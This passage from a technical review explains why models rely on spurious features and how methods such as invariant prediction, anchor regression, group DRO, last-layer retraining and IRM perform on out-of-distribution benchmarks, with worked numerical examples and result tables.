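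A strong core feature can also lower reliance without any special method. When *s* = 2, ordinary training with enough data would give the core feature twice the weight of the spurious one, and OOD accuracy would be 94.1%. Compared with the reliant weak model at 63.8%, this model has lower relative reliance and much higher accuracy, as claim (a) predicts. But the better core feature alone, with the weights left equal, would have brought accuracy to 85.6%, so crediting the whole difference to lower reliance would overstate its effect.

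The opposite problem arises when a method for reducing reliance also damages the core feature. At *a* = 0, the equal-weight classifier with *s* = 1 scores 76.0%. A method that removed its reliance completely but cut the core signal from 1 to 0.71 would also score 76.0%, and a larger cut would make the model worse. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) argues that something like this explains why specialised methods do not consistently beat ordinary training. The paper proves that a model which is optimal in every training environment will also be optimal in new ones if its internal representation depends only on the causes of the label and the training data cover all values of those causes. Many methods push towards such a representation. With few training environments, nobody can verify that a method has reached it, and trying to reach it may discard causal information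 that the new environment requires. The paper treats preserving that information as a separate, necessary condition and connects it with the success of ensembles, which combine several models and are less likely to lose a useful feature altogether.

### Why models rely on spurious features when core features suffice

In the two-feature model, ordinary training uses the spurious feature because the core feature is noisy. But networks also use the background to tell a cow from a camel, even though the animal's shape is normally enough. To find out why, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied deliberately easy tasks in which the core features determine the label completely and have the same distribution everywhere. The spurious feature takes two values in training, is independent of the core features once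 the label is fixed, and is a separate input. Linear classifiers still relied on it, and Nagarajan and colleagues identify two mechanisms that explain why.

They call one of them geometric skew. It affects the max-margin classifier, which separates the classes with the widest possible gap and which gradient descent approaches under some conditions. Suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels, and the training data contain many cows on grass and few on sand. The large group will include some cows that are hard to recognise, whose shape gives a core value of only 0.5, while the few cows on sand might all have values of 5 or more. Let grass count as +1 and sand as −1, and let the camels mirror the cows with opposite signs. A classifier that uses only shape has a boundary 0.5 from the nearest animal. Weights of 0.4 on shape and 0.8 on background increase that distance to about 1.1, so the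 max-margin classifier uses the background. If every cow then appears on sand, it misclassifies all cows with a core value below 2, which the shape-only classifier would have classified correctly.

Nagarajan and colleagues derive bounds on the weight that a max-margin classifier gives a spurious feature with values +1 and −1. Let *r* be the size of the smallest core weights that separate the minority group (cows on sand, camels on grass) with a fixed margin, divided by the size of the smallest that separate all the data. The spurious feature's weight is then between 1 − 2√*r* and 1/*r* − 1, on a scale where the nearest training examples have a score of 1. If *r* = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the feature moves an example's score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify the nearest examples. If *r* = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. A stronger correlation leaves fewer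 minority examples, which lowers *r* and increases reliance.

The other mechanism, statistical skew, comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. Early in training, all examples have similar influence, so the majority group, where the spurious feature agrees with the label, pushes up the weight on that feature. Later the gradients shrink and correct this very slowly. Without geometric skew, the ratio of the spurious part of the output to the core part falls as 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time, so halving the ratio requires squaring the training time. To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues built image datasets in which the spurious feature agreed with the label half the time, then duplicated the agreeing examples until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged, but neural networks trained on the duplicated data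 were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature.

These tasks are favourable to claim (b). A classifier that uses only the core features can be right every time in every environment, so removing reliance on the spurious feature need not lower ID accuracy. In ColoredMNIST, removing it does lower ID accuracy, because shape cannot predict the flipped labels. When reliance comes from skew rather than from missing information, a model can, at least in principle, stop using the spurious feature and keep its ID accuracy.

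Finding the spurious feature may be harder. In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues gave most training photographs of cats and dogs a bluish tint and the rest a greenish one. The tint was not correlated with the label, but accuracy still fell by at least 20 percentage points when all test images were greenish. They traced the drop to a correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels. A person looking at the pictures would not notice this correlation, and a measure of reliance on visible backgrounds or colours would miss it.

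### The worst-case argument for invariant predictors

A developer usually does not know how strong a spurious feature will be after deployment. One response is to choose the predictor with the best worst-case performance across environments, and this criterion is the basis of the main theoretical argument for invariant predictors.

The argument starts from a property of causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, note that the distribution of a target given all of its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on any other variable, but not on the target itself. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces this observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943 and connects it with worst-case prediction. Suppose that *y* = *x*β + ε, where *x* is the list of features, β holds the effects of the direct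 causes (and zeros for all other features), and ε is noise with the same distribution in every environment. A linear predictor *xb* then has the error

*y* − *xb* = *x*(β − *b*) + ε

If *b* = β, the error is just ε, whatever happens to the features. For any other *b*, some intervention can make *x*(β − *b*) arbitrarily large. The causal coefficients therefore have the smallest worst-case squared error:

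β = argmin over *b* of the maximum over environments *e* of E[(*yᵉ* − *xᵉb*)²]

Bühlmann's argument requires that the environment does not act directly on the target or change the mechanism that links the features to the target. The argument can fail if the features and the target have hidden common causes.

In the two-feature model, the label causes both features, but the reasoning still applies because the core feature's relation to the label is stable. With any positive weight on the spurious feature, accuracy approaches zero as *a* becomes more negative. At a weight of 0.1, accuracy falls to 16% when *a* = −20. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) analyse a similar model with many features in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*. They point out that a linear classifier with any non-zero weight on spurious features can have an arbitrarily high loss in an unseen environment, because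 that environment may reverse and magnify the training correlation.

But few developers need to expect a shift as extreme as *a* = −20, where the feature is twenty times as strong as in training and points the other way. If *a* can only lie between some lowest value *m* and 1, the weight that gives the best worst-case performance is *m* when *m* is positive and zero otherwise. Ignoring the spurious feature is therefore safest when it could become useless or misleading, while a smaller but positive weight is safer if the feature is sure to keep some of its value.

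The guarantee also concerns the worst-case environment, which may not be the one where a model is used. The core-only classifier scores 84.1% in every environment, which is 8 points lower than the equal-weight classifier if the new environment resembles the old one. So the worst-case argument does not establish claim (b) for a particular test set, and it does not address claim (a). It supports using invariant predictors to protect against harmful shifts, but the value of that protection depends on the risk of such a shift.

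The argument also assumes that the developer knows which features to keep. Peters and colleagues propose learning this from data with a method called invariant causal prediction. It tests whether the target's relation to each subset of features is the same in all training environments, and keeps only the features that appear in every subset that passes. With tests at the 5% level, the probability that the result contains only direct causes is at least 95%. The method avoids false discoveries by keeping few features when the environments are too similar. If the environments were identical, many unrelated subsets would pass, and if those subsets had no feature in common, the method would keep none.

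Wald and colleagues use calibration instead. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 90% are positive. In the two-feature model, the equal-weight classifier can be perfectly calibrated in training, but at *a* = 0.4 only 82% of its "90%" cases are positive. The core-only classifier stays calibrated at both strengths. Wald and colleagues prove that if a linear classifier in their model is calibrated in more than twice as many training environments as there are spurious features, it gives all of those features zero weight. The environments must differ from one another, in a sense that excludes only special coincidences. The proof therefore needs three environments for one spurious feature and 201 for a hundred, which is more than most datasets have.

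### Shifts of limited size

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, replace protection against every possible shift with protection up to a chosen size. Their method needs an "anchor", a variable such as the hospital or the time period that accounts for some of the differences within the training data and that the other variables do not influence. Anchor regression splits each prediction error into the part that the anchor explains linearly and the remainder, then minimises

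average squared remainder + γ × average squared part explained by the anchor

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises errors that vary systematically between groups such as hospitals. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in linear causal models, this sum equals the worst expected squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts are in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, and their maximum size grows with √γ. A developer who expects future hospitals to differ about twice as much as those in training could therefore choose γ = 4.

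Their example has one feature *x*, a target *y* and a hidden variable *h*:

*x* = *A* + *h* + noise

*y* = *x* + 2*h* + noise

The anchor *A* is +1 or −1 in training, and *h* and both noise terms have variance 1. Raising *x* by 1 raises *y* by 1, so the causal coefficient is 1. Least squares gives 1.67, because a high *x* is also a sign of a high *h*. That extra 0.67 is useful as long as variation in *x* comes from *h* to the same degree as in training. In a new environment, a constant *t* replaces *A*, and a large *t* makes *x* high without any change in *h*. The expected squared error of a predictor with coefficient *b* works out as

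(1 − *b*)²*t*² + (3 − *b*)² + (1 − *b*)² + 1

Anchor regression with γ = 5 has a coefficient of about 1.29. The formula gives the following errors.

| Shift *t* | Least squares (*b* = 1.67) | Anchor regression, γ = 5 (*b* = 1.29) | Causal coefficient (*b* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 (size in training) | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

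Least squares is the best of the three up to a shift of about 1.5, and the causal coefficient is best only beyond about 3.5. In between, the best choice is a predictor with some reliance, but less than least squares has. This is the regression counterpart of the earlier result that the best weight on a weakened spurious feature lies between zero and its training value.

Anchor regression does not protect against shifts in directions in which the anchor never moved the training data, and someone still has to choose γ. But choosing γ makes the size of the expected shift an explicit assumption, which is an advantage over full invariance, which implicitly assumes that shifts could be unlimited.

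### Adapting to the new environment without labels

Fixing the weight on a spurious feature means guessing how that feature will relate to the label in the new environment. Data from that environment, even without labels, can make the guess unnecessary. In the two-feature model, the average product of the two features in the new environment equals *a*, because their noise terms are independent and *y*² = 1. A developer could estimate *a* from unlabelled inputs and set the weight to match. At *a* = −1, this would give 92.1% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for the core-only classifier, because a reversed feature is as informative as the original.

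*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* develops this idea into a general method, Stable Feature Boosting (SFB). A predictor that uses only stable features assigns provisional labels, called pseudo-labels, to data from the new environment. A second predictor learns to predict these from the unstable features, and a formula then corrects for the errors in the pseudo-labels:

P(*Y* = 1 | unstable features) = (P(pseudo-label = 1 | unstable features) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

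Here ε₀ and ε₁ are the accuracies of the pseudo-labels on the two classes. SFB can estimate both without true labels if the stable predictor's probabilities are accurate.

In ColoredMNIST, for example, shape gives one class a probability of 75%. SFB draws each pseudo-label at random with that probability, so pseudo-labels are right 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. If red went with label 1 in training but only 10% of red test images have label 1, then 0.1 × 0.625 + 0.9 × 0.375 = 40% of red test images receive pseudo-label 1. The correction formula recovers the true proportion, (0.40 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.10. SFB then combines shape and colour by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of the label's overall frequency.

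Eastwood and colleagues prove that, with unlimited unlabelled data, this procedure reaches the best possible predictor for the new environment if three conditions hold. The features treated as stable must in fact be stable, they must carry some information about the label in the new environment, and they must be independent of the unstable features given the label. A weak stable predictor is enough in principle but requires more data.

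The independence condition is the hardest to check. If the noise terms in the two-feature model had a correlation of 0.3, the average product of the features would be *a* + 0.3, and a useless spurious feature would look informative. Unlabelled data alone are not enough to separate *a* from the noise correlation.

In experiments, SFB did best where the spurious feature was artificial. On a synthetic dataset whose spurious feature reversed at test time, ordinary training scored 9.9%, invariant risk minimisation 74.9% and SFB 89.2%, close to the maximum of 90%. On ColoredMNIST it reached 88.1%, compared with 89.9% for a model trained on labelled test data. It also scored 88.6% on synthetic data that violated the independence condition, perhaps because the violation was weak in the test environment. Gains on more realistic images were smaller. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons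 and sketches, adaptation raised accuracy on sketches from 69.7% to 71.8%. On Camelyon17, which contains medical images from several hospitals, all the methods performed about equally well when properly tuned.

SFB is hard to reconcile with all three claims about reliance. Its adapted ColoredMNIST model relies heavily on colour, yet it is far more accurate at test time than a model that ignores colour. Models trained in the ordinary way do badly on this dataset because they apply the relation between colour and label from training unchanged at test time.

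### Choosing a predictor with a few labelled examples

A few labelled examples from the new environment can help decide whether an invariant predictor is the better choice. Kostin and colleagues study how many are needed, starting from their skin-cancer example. In its numerical form, the target *Y* is the sum of two causes and a noise term. Each of two symptoms equals *Y* plus its own noise, and every noise term has variance 1. In the new population, the two causes and one symptom shift by *t*, while the other symptom depends on *Y* as before.

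| Features used | Expected squared error in the new population |
|---|---|
| Causes only | 1 |
| Causes and stable symptom | 1/2 |
| Causes and both symptoms | 1/3 + *t*²/9 |

The causes leave the noise in *Y* unexplained, so a predictor that uses only the causes has a mean squared error of 1, the variance of that noise. Each symptom provides a noisy measurement of the noise, so adding one symptom lowers the error to 1/2 and adding both lowers it to 1/3. The full predictor gives the unstable symptom a weight of 1/3, so shifting that symptom by *t* moves the prediction by *t*/3 and adds *t*²/9 to the mean squared error.

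Of the three predictors, the one with all features is best for shifts below √(3/2), about 1.22, and the one without the unstable symptom is best for larger shifts. Removing the stable symptom as well doubles the error at every size of shift. Claim (c), that withholding unstable or non-causal inputs raises OOD accuracy, is therefore true only for the unstable symptom, and only when the shift is large.

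If the developer doesn't know *t*, labelled examples from the new population can show which predictor to use. Suppose there are *M* candidate predictors, each trained on plentiful data from the old population with a different set of features, and *n* labelled examples from the new one. The risk margin Δ is the difference in expected squared error between a candidate and the best candidate. Picking the candidate with the lowest average error on the *n* examples can, in general, require a margin of order √(log *M* / *n*). Kostin and colleagues give a procedure that needs a margin of order only (log *M*)/*n*. With 512 candidates and a margin of 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the first method can require about 620 examples, while their procedure needs about 62.

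The procedure first fits a new model using only half of the labelled examples and discards every candidate that differs too much from it. If no candidates remain, it returns the new model. Otherwise it uses the other half to form a weighted average of the remaining candidates, discards those far from the average, and repeats until the set stops changing. The first step guards against negative transfer, in which using old data makes predictions worse than using the new examples alone. The guarantee requires a minimum number of examples that grows slightly faster than the number of features, however large the margin is.

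Kostin and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better. With fewer than *c*/Δ examples, for some constant *c*, any rule for choosing between two candidates will, for some pairs of populations, pick the worse one with at least a fixed probability. Methods that combine the candidates or build a new predictor can still have an excess error of at least Δ/8. This matches the procedure's dependence on the margin, but whether the factor log *M* is necessary for larger collections remains open.

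In the skin-cancer example, the margin between the full predictor and the one without the unstable symptom is the absolute value of 1/6 − *t*²/9. It is 0.17 at *t* = 0, zero at *t* = 1.22 and 0.83 at *t* = 3. A few examples are therefore enough to recognise a large shift. Near the crossover, a few examples cannot identify the better predictor, but choosing the wrong one makes little difference. In simulations with four labelled examples, the procedure did worse than the invariant predictor at medium shifts, especially with many candidates. This problem was much smaller with eight examples. At large shifts, the procedure settled on the invariant predictor in both cases.

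Causal knowledge reduces the number of candidate subsets, though sometimes not by much. Kostin and colleagues construct a case in which every feature but one causes the target and only the remaining feature shifts. Someone who knew this would still have to consider more than half of all possible subsets, because each of those is the best choice for some shift of that one feature. With ten features, at least 513 of the 1,024 subsets would remain.

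Invariance methods can also fail when the training environments differ in too few ways. If two training populations in the skin-cancer example differ only in one of the causes, invariant causal prediction selects only that cause. A predictor built on it alone is not invariant when the other cause shifts, and its error then has no upper limit. Invariant risk minimisation gives the same predictor as ordinary training here, because nothing in the training populations shows that the symptom is unstable.

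Kostin and colleagues tested their procedure on three real datasets. The clearest support for invariance comes from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a lamp, polarising filters and sensors, whose causal structure is known from its construction. They trained linear models on three settings of the device and tested them after a strong intervention on another variable. Ordinary training had the largest error, followed by anchor regression and then invariant causal prediction. Their procedure had a low error with few labelled examples and continued to outperform simple selection as the number of labelled examples grew.

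Kostin and colleagues used gene-expression data to predict the activity of one gene from nine others. Invariant causal prediction rejected every subset of features, probably because many unmeasured genes influence the measured ones, and its predictor became a constant. They had to treat all 512 subsets as candidates.

The third test was to predict the brightness of the tunnel's lamp from camera images. Kostin and colleagues trained linear models on the output of CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and captions, using ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation, and a method that minimises the loss in the worst training environment. All three methods produced very similar models, which made large errors in the new setting. The researchers attribute this to training environments that differed too little and features rich enough to fit every environment at once. The specialised methods'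 failure here therefore does not test claim (b).

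## Experiments that plant a spurious feature and train models not to use it

Researchers can test claim (b), that making a given model less reliant on spurious features raises its OOD accuracy, most directly by planting a spurious feature in the training data. They train some models normally and others with a method that discourages use of the feature, then compare them on data where the feature is misleading. Such methods have raised accuracy on the hardest images by up to 40 points on datasets built for this purpose, but have done little or no better than normal training on most other benchmarks.

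### Datasets with a known spurious feature

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds in front of a forest. Label and background together divide the training set into four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

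Studies that use Waterbirds usually report both average accuracy and worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy weights the groups by their share of the training data, so it measures ID accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group that the model classifies least accurately. A classifier that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Worst-group accuracy is also the lowest accuracy a model could have in any new environment that mixes the same four groups in different proportions. It therefore measures worst-case OOD accuracy, but only for backgrounds the model has already seen.

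Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the spurious feature. This correlation was already present in the photographs, not planted. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so "dark" is the better guess for either gender if nothing else is known, but using gender can still make a model less likely to answer "blond" for a man.

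*Spawrious* uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds, which gives control over the background of every picture. In the one-to-one version, each breed appears on its own background in 97% of images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining training images show all breeds on the same background. At test time, each breed appears on a background that was paired with another breed in training. In the many-to-many version, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds, the other two share another pair, and the pairs swap at test time.

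### Group distributionally robust optimisation

The 56 waterbirds on land are only about 1% of the examples that ordinary training averages over. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of the group with the highest average loss. It requires a group label for every training image. Sagawa and colleagues train it as follows:

1. Give every group the same weight.
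2. Draw a training example and compute the model's loss on it.
3. Multiply the weight of that example's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Update the model by gradient descent, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

At first, group DRO helped little on two of the three datasets. Large networks can memorise their training data, so training loss was near zero in every group and group DRO had almost nothing left to reduce. On CelebA, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% for both group DRO and ERM.

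Group DRO worked much better with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. A large penalty on the size of the network's weights raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 76.9% to 84.6%. The same penalty lowered ERM's from 60.0% to 21.3%, because a model that cannot fit every example achieves the lowest average loss by fitting the common ones rather than the rare ones. Sagawa and colleagues then added a term C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size, because small groups show a larger gap between training and test accuracy. The term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

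The table gives their results after tuning, along with those of a simpler method that samples all groups equally often. It includes results on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words such as "never" often accompany the label "contradiction".

| Worst-group / average accuracy (%) | ERM | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 / 97.0 | 88.0 / 95.1 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
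| CelebA | 47.8 / 94.9 | 83.3 / 92.9 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 / 82.8 | 64.8 / 81.2 | 77.7 / 81.4 |

Group DRO's improvement on Waterbirds lowers average accuracy by 3.5 points, so its value depends on how often backgrounds are mismatched in the new environment. If each method's accuracy on both mismatched groups equalled its worst-group accuracy, ERM would score about 98.8% on matched backgrounds and group DRO about 93.6%. ERM would then be more accurate overall wherever fewer than about 16% of backgrounds were mismatched. The true threshold is probably higher, since ERM is likely to do better on one mismatched group than on the other.

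Group DRO can improve worst-group accuracy even when the groups are only approximately right. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" in the group definitions and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO trained on these groups reached 78.9% worst-group accuracy on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM.

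### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that changing only these final weights can be enough. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has four steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM.
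2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take held-out data with group labels and reduce every group to the size of the smallest.
4. Fit a new last layer to these balanced data by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Repeat with ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

| Worst-group / average accuracy (%) | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
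| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 55.6 / 92.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 |

DFR needs group labels only for a small held-out set, but it roughly matches group DRO on three of these datasets and trails it by three points on MultiNLI.

Retraining only the last layer works because the earlier layers have usually already extracted the core features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every background matched the type of bird. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%.

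Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR to find out what group DRO changes inside a network. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90%. Across six image and text datasets, no specialised method beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had a retrained last layer. DFR also did not improve the best group DRO models. In these experiments, therefore, the models differed in their reliance on spurious features mostly because their last layers weighted the features differently, and group DRO improved those weights more than it improved the features themselves.

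This finding is limited because the networks were pre-trained on ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues took a network they had never trained on Waterbirds, fitted a last layer to balanced data, and reached 88.2%, so pre-training provided much of the network's ability to recognise birds. When they instead trained on Waterbirds from random weights and then applied DFR, they reached only 56%. They advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well a method learns features.

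The core features can also be missing. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, they could not accurately tell cars from trucks using the network's features, although they could identify the bottom image when it was simpler. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes in their later layers. They fitted the new classifier to features from all layers and got significantly higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

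### Invariant risk minimisation

Group DRO and DFR both need someone to identify the spurious feature and label it. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs only training data from several environments. In the version that Arjovsky and colleagues trained, the total loss is

Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

where *f* is the network's output, Rₑ(f) is its average loss in environment *e*, and *w* is a factor that multiplies the output and so makes predictions more or less confident. If changing the confidence slightly would lower the loss in some environment, the derivative there is not zero and the penalty is positive.

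On ColoredMNIST, a model that uses only colour is 85% confident after training on the pooled data. This is too high for the environment where colour matches the label 80% of the time and too low for the one where it matches 90% of the time, so IRM adds a penalty of about 0.0075λ in each. A shape-only model with 75% confidence has no penalty but a higher average loss (0.56 compared with 0.42). IRM's objective is therefore lower for shape than for colour only if λ is above about 19. With a smaller λ, IRM can learn to use colour, as ERM does.

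On *Spawrious*, IRM did not consistently beat ERM. The table gives OOD accuracy for two network sizes, averaged over the six versions of the dataset. CORAL penalises differences between environments in the mean and covariance of a network's features. In distribution, every method scored 98% to 99%.

| OOD accuracy (%) | Smaller network (ResNet-18) | Larger network (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.1 | 70.2 |
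| IRM | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| Group DRO | 63.5 | 72.6 |
| CORAL | 70.8 | 77.5 |

The errors suggest that backgrounds were responsible. In the hardest one-to-one version, ERM's most common error was misclassifying dachshunds as Labradors. The test dachshunds were pictured in snow, as most Labradors had been in the training images.

The design of the one-to-one version probably explains why IRM did not help more. In training, each breed's own background never appears with another breed, and the common background appears equally often with all four. If the desert is the bulldog's background, for example, every desert image in both training environments shows a bulldog. The environments differ only in how often each background appears. The relation between background and breed is the same in both, so IRM's penalty does not discourage the network from using the backgrounds. CORAL can respond to differences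 in frequency, which may be why it did better. In the many-to-many version, the link between a pair of breeds and its pair of backgrounds also holds in every training environment.

Group DRO had less information here than on Waterbirds, because its groups were the two training environments rather than combinations of breed and background. It therefore could not single out the rare images of a breed on the common background.

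### Results on ordinary benchmarks and hospital data

The evidence against claim (b) comes mainly from tests that were not designed around one known feature. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare methods on DomainBed, a test suite with seven image datasets. When they chose settings on the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% on unseen environments, IRM 66.0%, group DRO 65.5% and CORAL 67.2%. When they chose settings on the test environment, IRM averaged 69.2% and ERM 68.9%. IRM's lead comes entirely from ColoredMNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% and ERM 70.7%.

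ERM was a strong baseline partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier studies and tuned it carefully. For most of the datasets, they also randomly cropped and flipped the training images, varied their colours and turned 10% of them grey. They describe such changes as a way of removing features, since a model cannot rely on a colour that keeps changing. Their ERM models may therefore have relied less on some spurious features than ERM models trained without these changes, which makes the comparison a weaker test of claim (b).

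In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared ERM with seven alternatives on two tasks, predicting from intensive-care records whether a patient would die in hospital and diagnosing diseases from chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

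No method consistently beat ERM on the original X-rays, where the test images came from a hospital in Spain and the training images from the United States. On the intensive-care data, ERM did as well in the unseen region as models that had trained on that region, so the data did not really test out-of-distribution generalisation. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened the penalties for non-invariance on these data, performance fell.

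They then planted a spurious feature in the intensive-care records by adding a copy of the outcome with some values flipped. In the test region, 90% of the planted values were wrong. The table shows results for different error rates in training, averaged over three training regions. "Intermediate region" means they chose each model's settings on a separate region where half of the planted values were wrong.

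| Planted values wrong in training | ERM, settings chosen on training regions | Best alternative, same choice | ERM, settings chosen on intermediate region | Best alternative, same choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.678 | 0.733 |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.697 | 0.757 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

Without the planted feature, ERM scored 0.87 to 0.88. The alternatives to ERM helped most when the planted feature was highly predictive in training, but still recovered only a small part of the drop in score. These gains also somewhat overstate the methods' benefit, since the best of seven methods will often beat ERM by chance. In the first row, choosing settings on the intermediate region raised ERM's score by 0.37, several times more than any change of method did.

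Larger differences between training regions also helped. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added outcome-related noise to patients' admission weights. ERM's score rose from 0.388 to 0.556 when they made the noise's relation to the outcome vary more between regions. This fits the theory that a method can identify a feature as unstable only if its relation to the outcome varies between training environments.

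### Correlation shift and diversity shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation for these conflicting results, distinguishing two ways in which non-causal features can change between training and test data. In a correlation shift, the features take values seen in training but their relation to the label changes, as when waterbirds are pictured on land instead of water. In a diversity shift, the features take values that never occurred in training, as when a classifier trained on photographs and paintings is tested on sketches.

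Let p(z) and q(z) be the frequencies of a feature value z in training and at test. The two measures are

diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over values that occur in only one of the two environments

correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z)·q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|, over values that occur in both

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. If two equally common backgrounds match the label 95% of the time in training and 50% at test, the correlation shift is 0.45 and the diversity shift is 0. If only image style changes, and every test image is a sketch but no training image is, the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0. Ye and colleagues apply the measures to real images by training a network to distinguish the training environment from the test environment and estimating the frequencies from its features.

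Most of the datasets showed mainly one kind of shift. PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, three of the seven datasets in DomainBed, showed mainly diversity shift. So did the hospital images in Camelyon17. ERM averaged 70.5% on these four datasets, and only one of 15 specialised methods averaged more, at 71.1%. ColoredMNIST and CelebA showed mainly correlation shift. Most methods beat ERM on at most one of the two kinds of dataset.

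This helps explain much of the disagreement. Group DRO and DFR reduce a model's reliance on the link between background and label, which helps when that link no longer holds. It does little to help a network recognise a giraffe in a pencil sketch, because the giraffe itself looks unfamiliar. *OoD-Bench* does not explain everything, since IRM had trouble with the correlation shift in *Spawrious*. Results also depend on how much information a method is given about the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, group DRO is given each image's background label, but in DomainBed it is given only the environment each image comes from.

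*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the distinction and describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the probability of a label given the inputs does not.

### Benchmarks that disagree about the best method

Even benchmarks designed to test spurious correlations rank methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. Results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA, and negatively correlated with those on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

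Bell and colleagues propose that a valid benchmark should meet three conditions. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree with others that pose a similar problem. To judge similarity, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

K = log [ likelihood of the worst group's labels under a reweighted model / the same likelihood under ERM ]

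The reweighted model is trained with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. If K is near zero, discouraging use of the spurious feature makes little difference to the worst group. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++. The low accuracies on NICO++ therefore seem to have other causes, and a method that is good at removing reliance on the spurious feature has no particular advantage there.

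One benchmark made from ImageNet photographs failed all three conditions, and MultiNLI failed the third. K was slightly negative for MultiNLI, which fits the earlier result that sampling its groups equally lowered worst-group accuracy. Bell and colleagues suggest computing K for a new dataset and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. On five of eight datasets this worked better than choosing by average performance over benchmarks, though often by only a point or two. They also argue that researchers should stop using CelebA, because its binary gender labels reinforce views that could harm people who do not fit them.

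### Large learning rates

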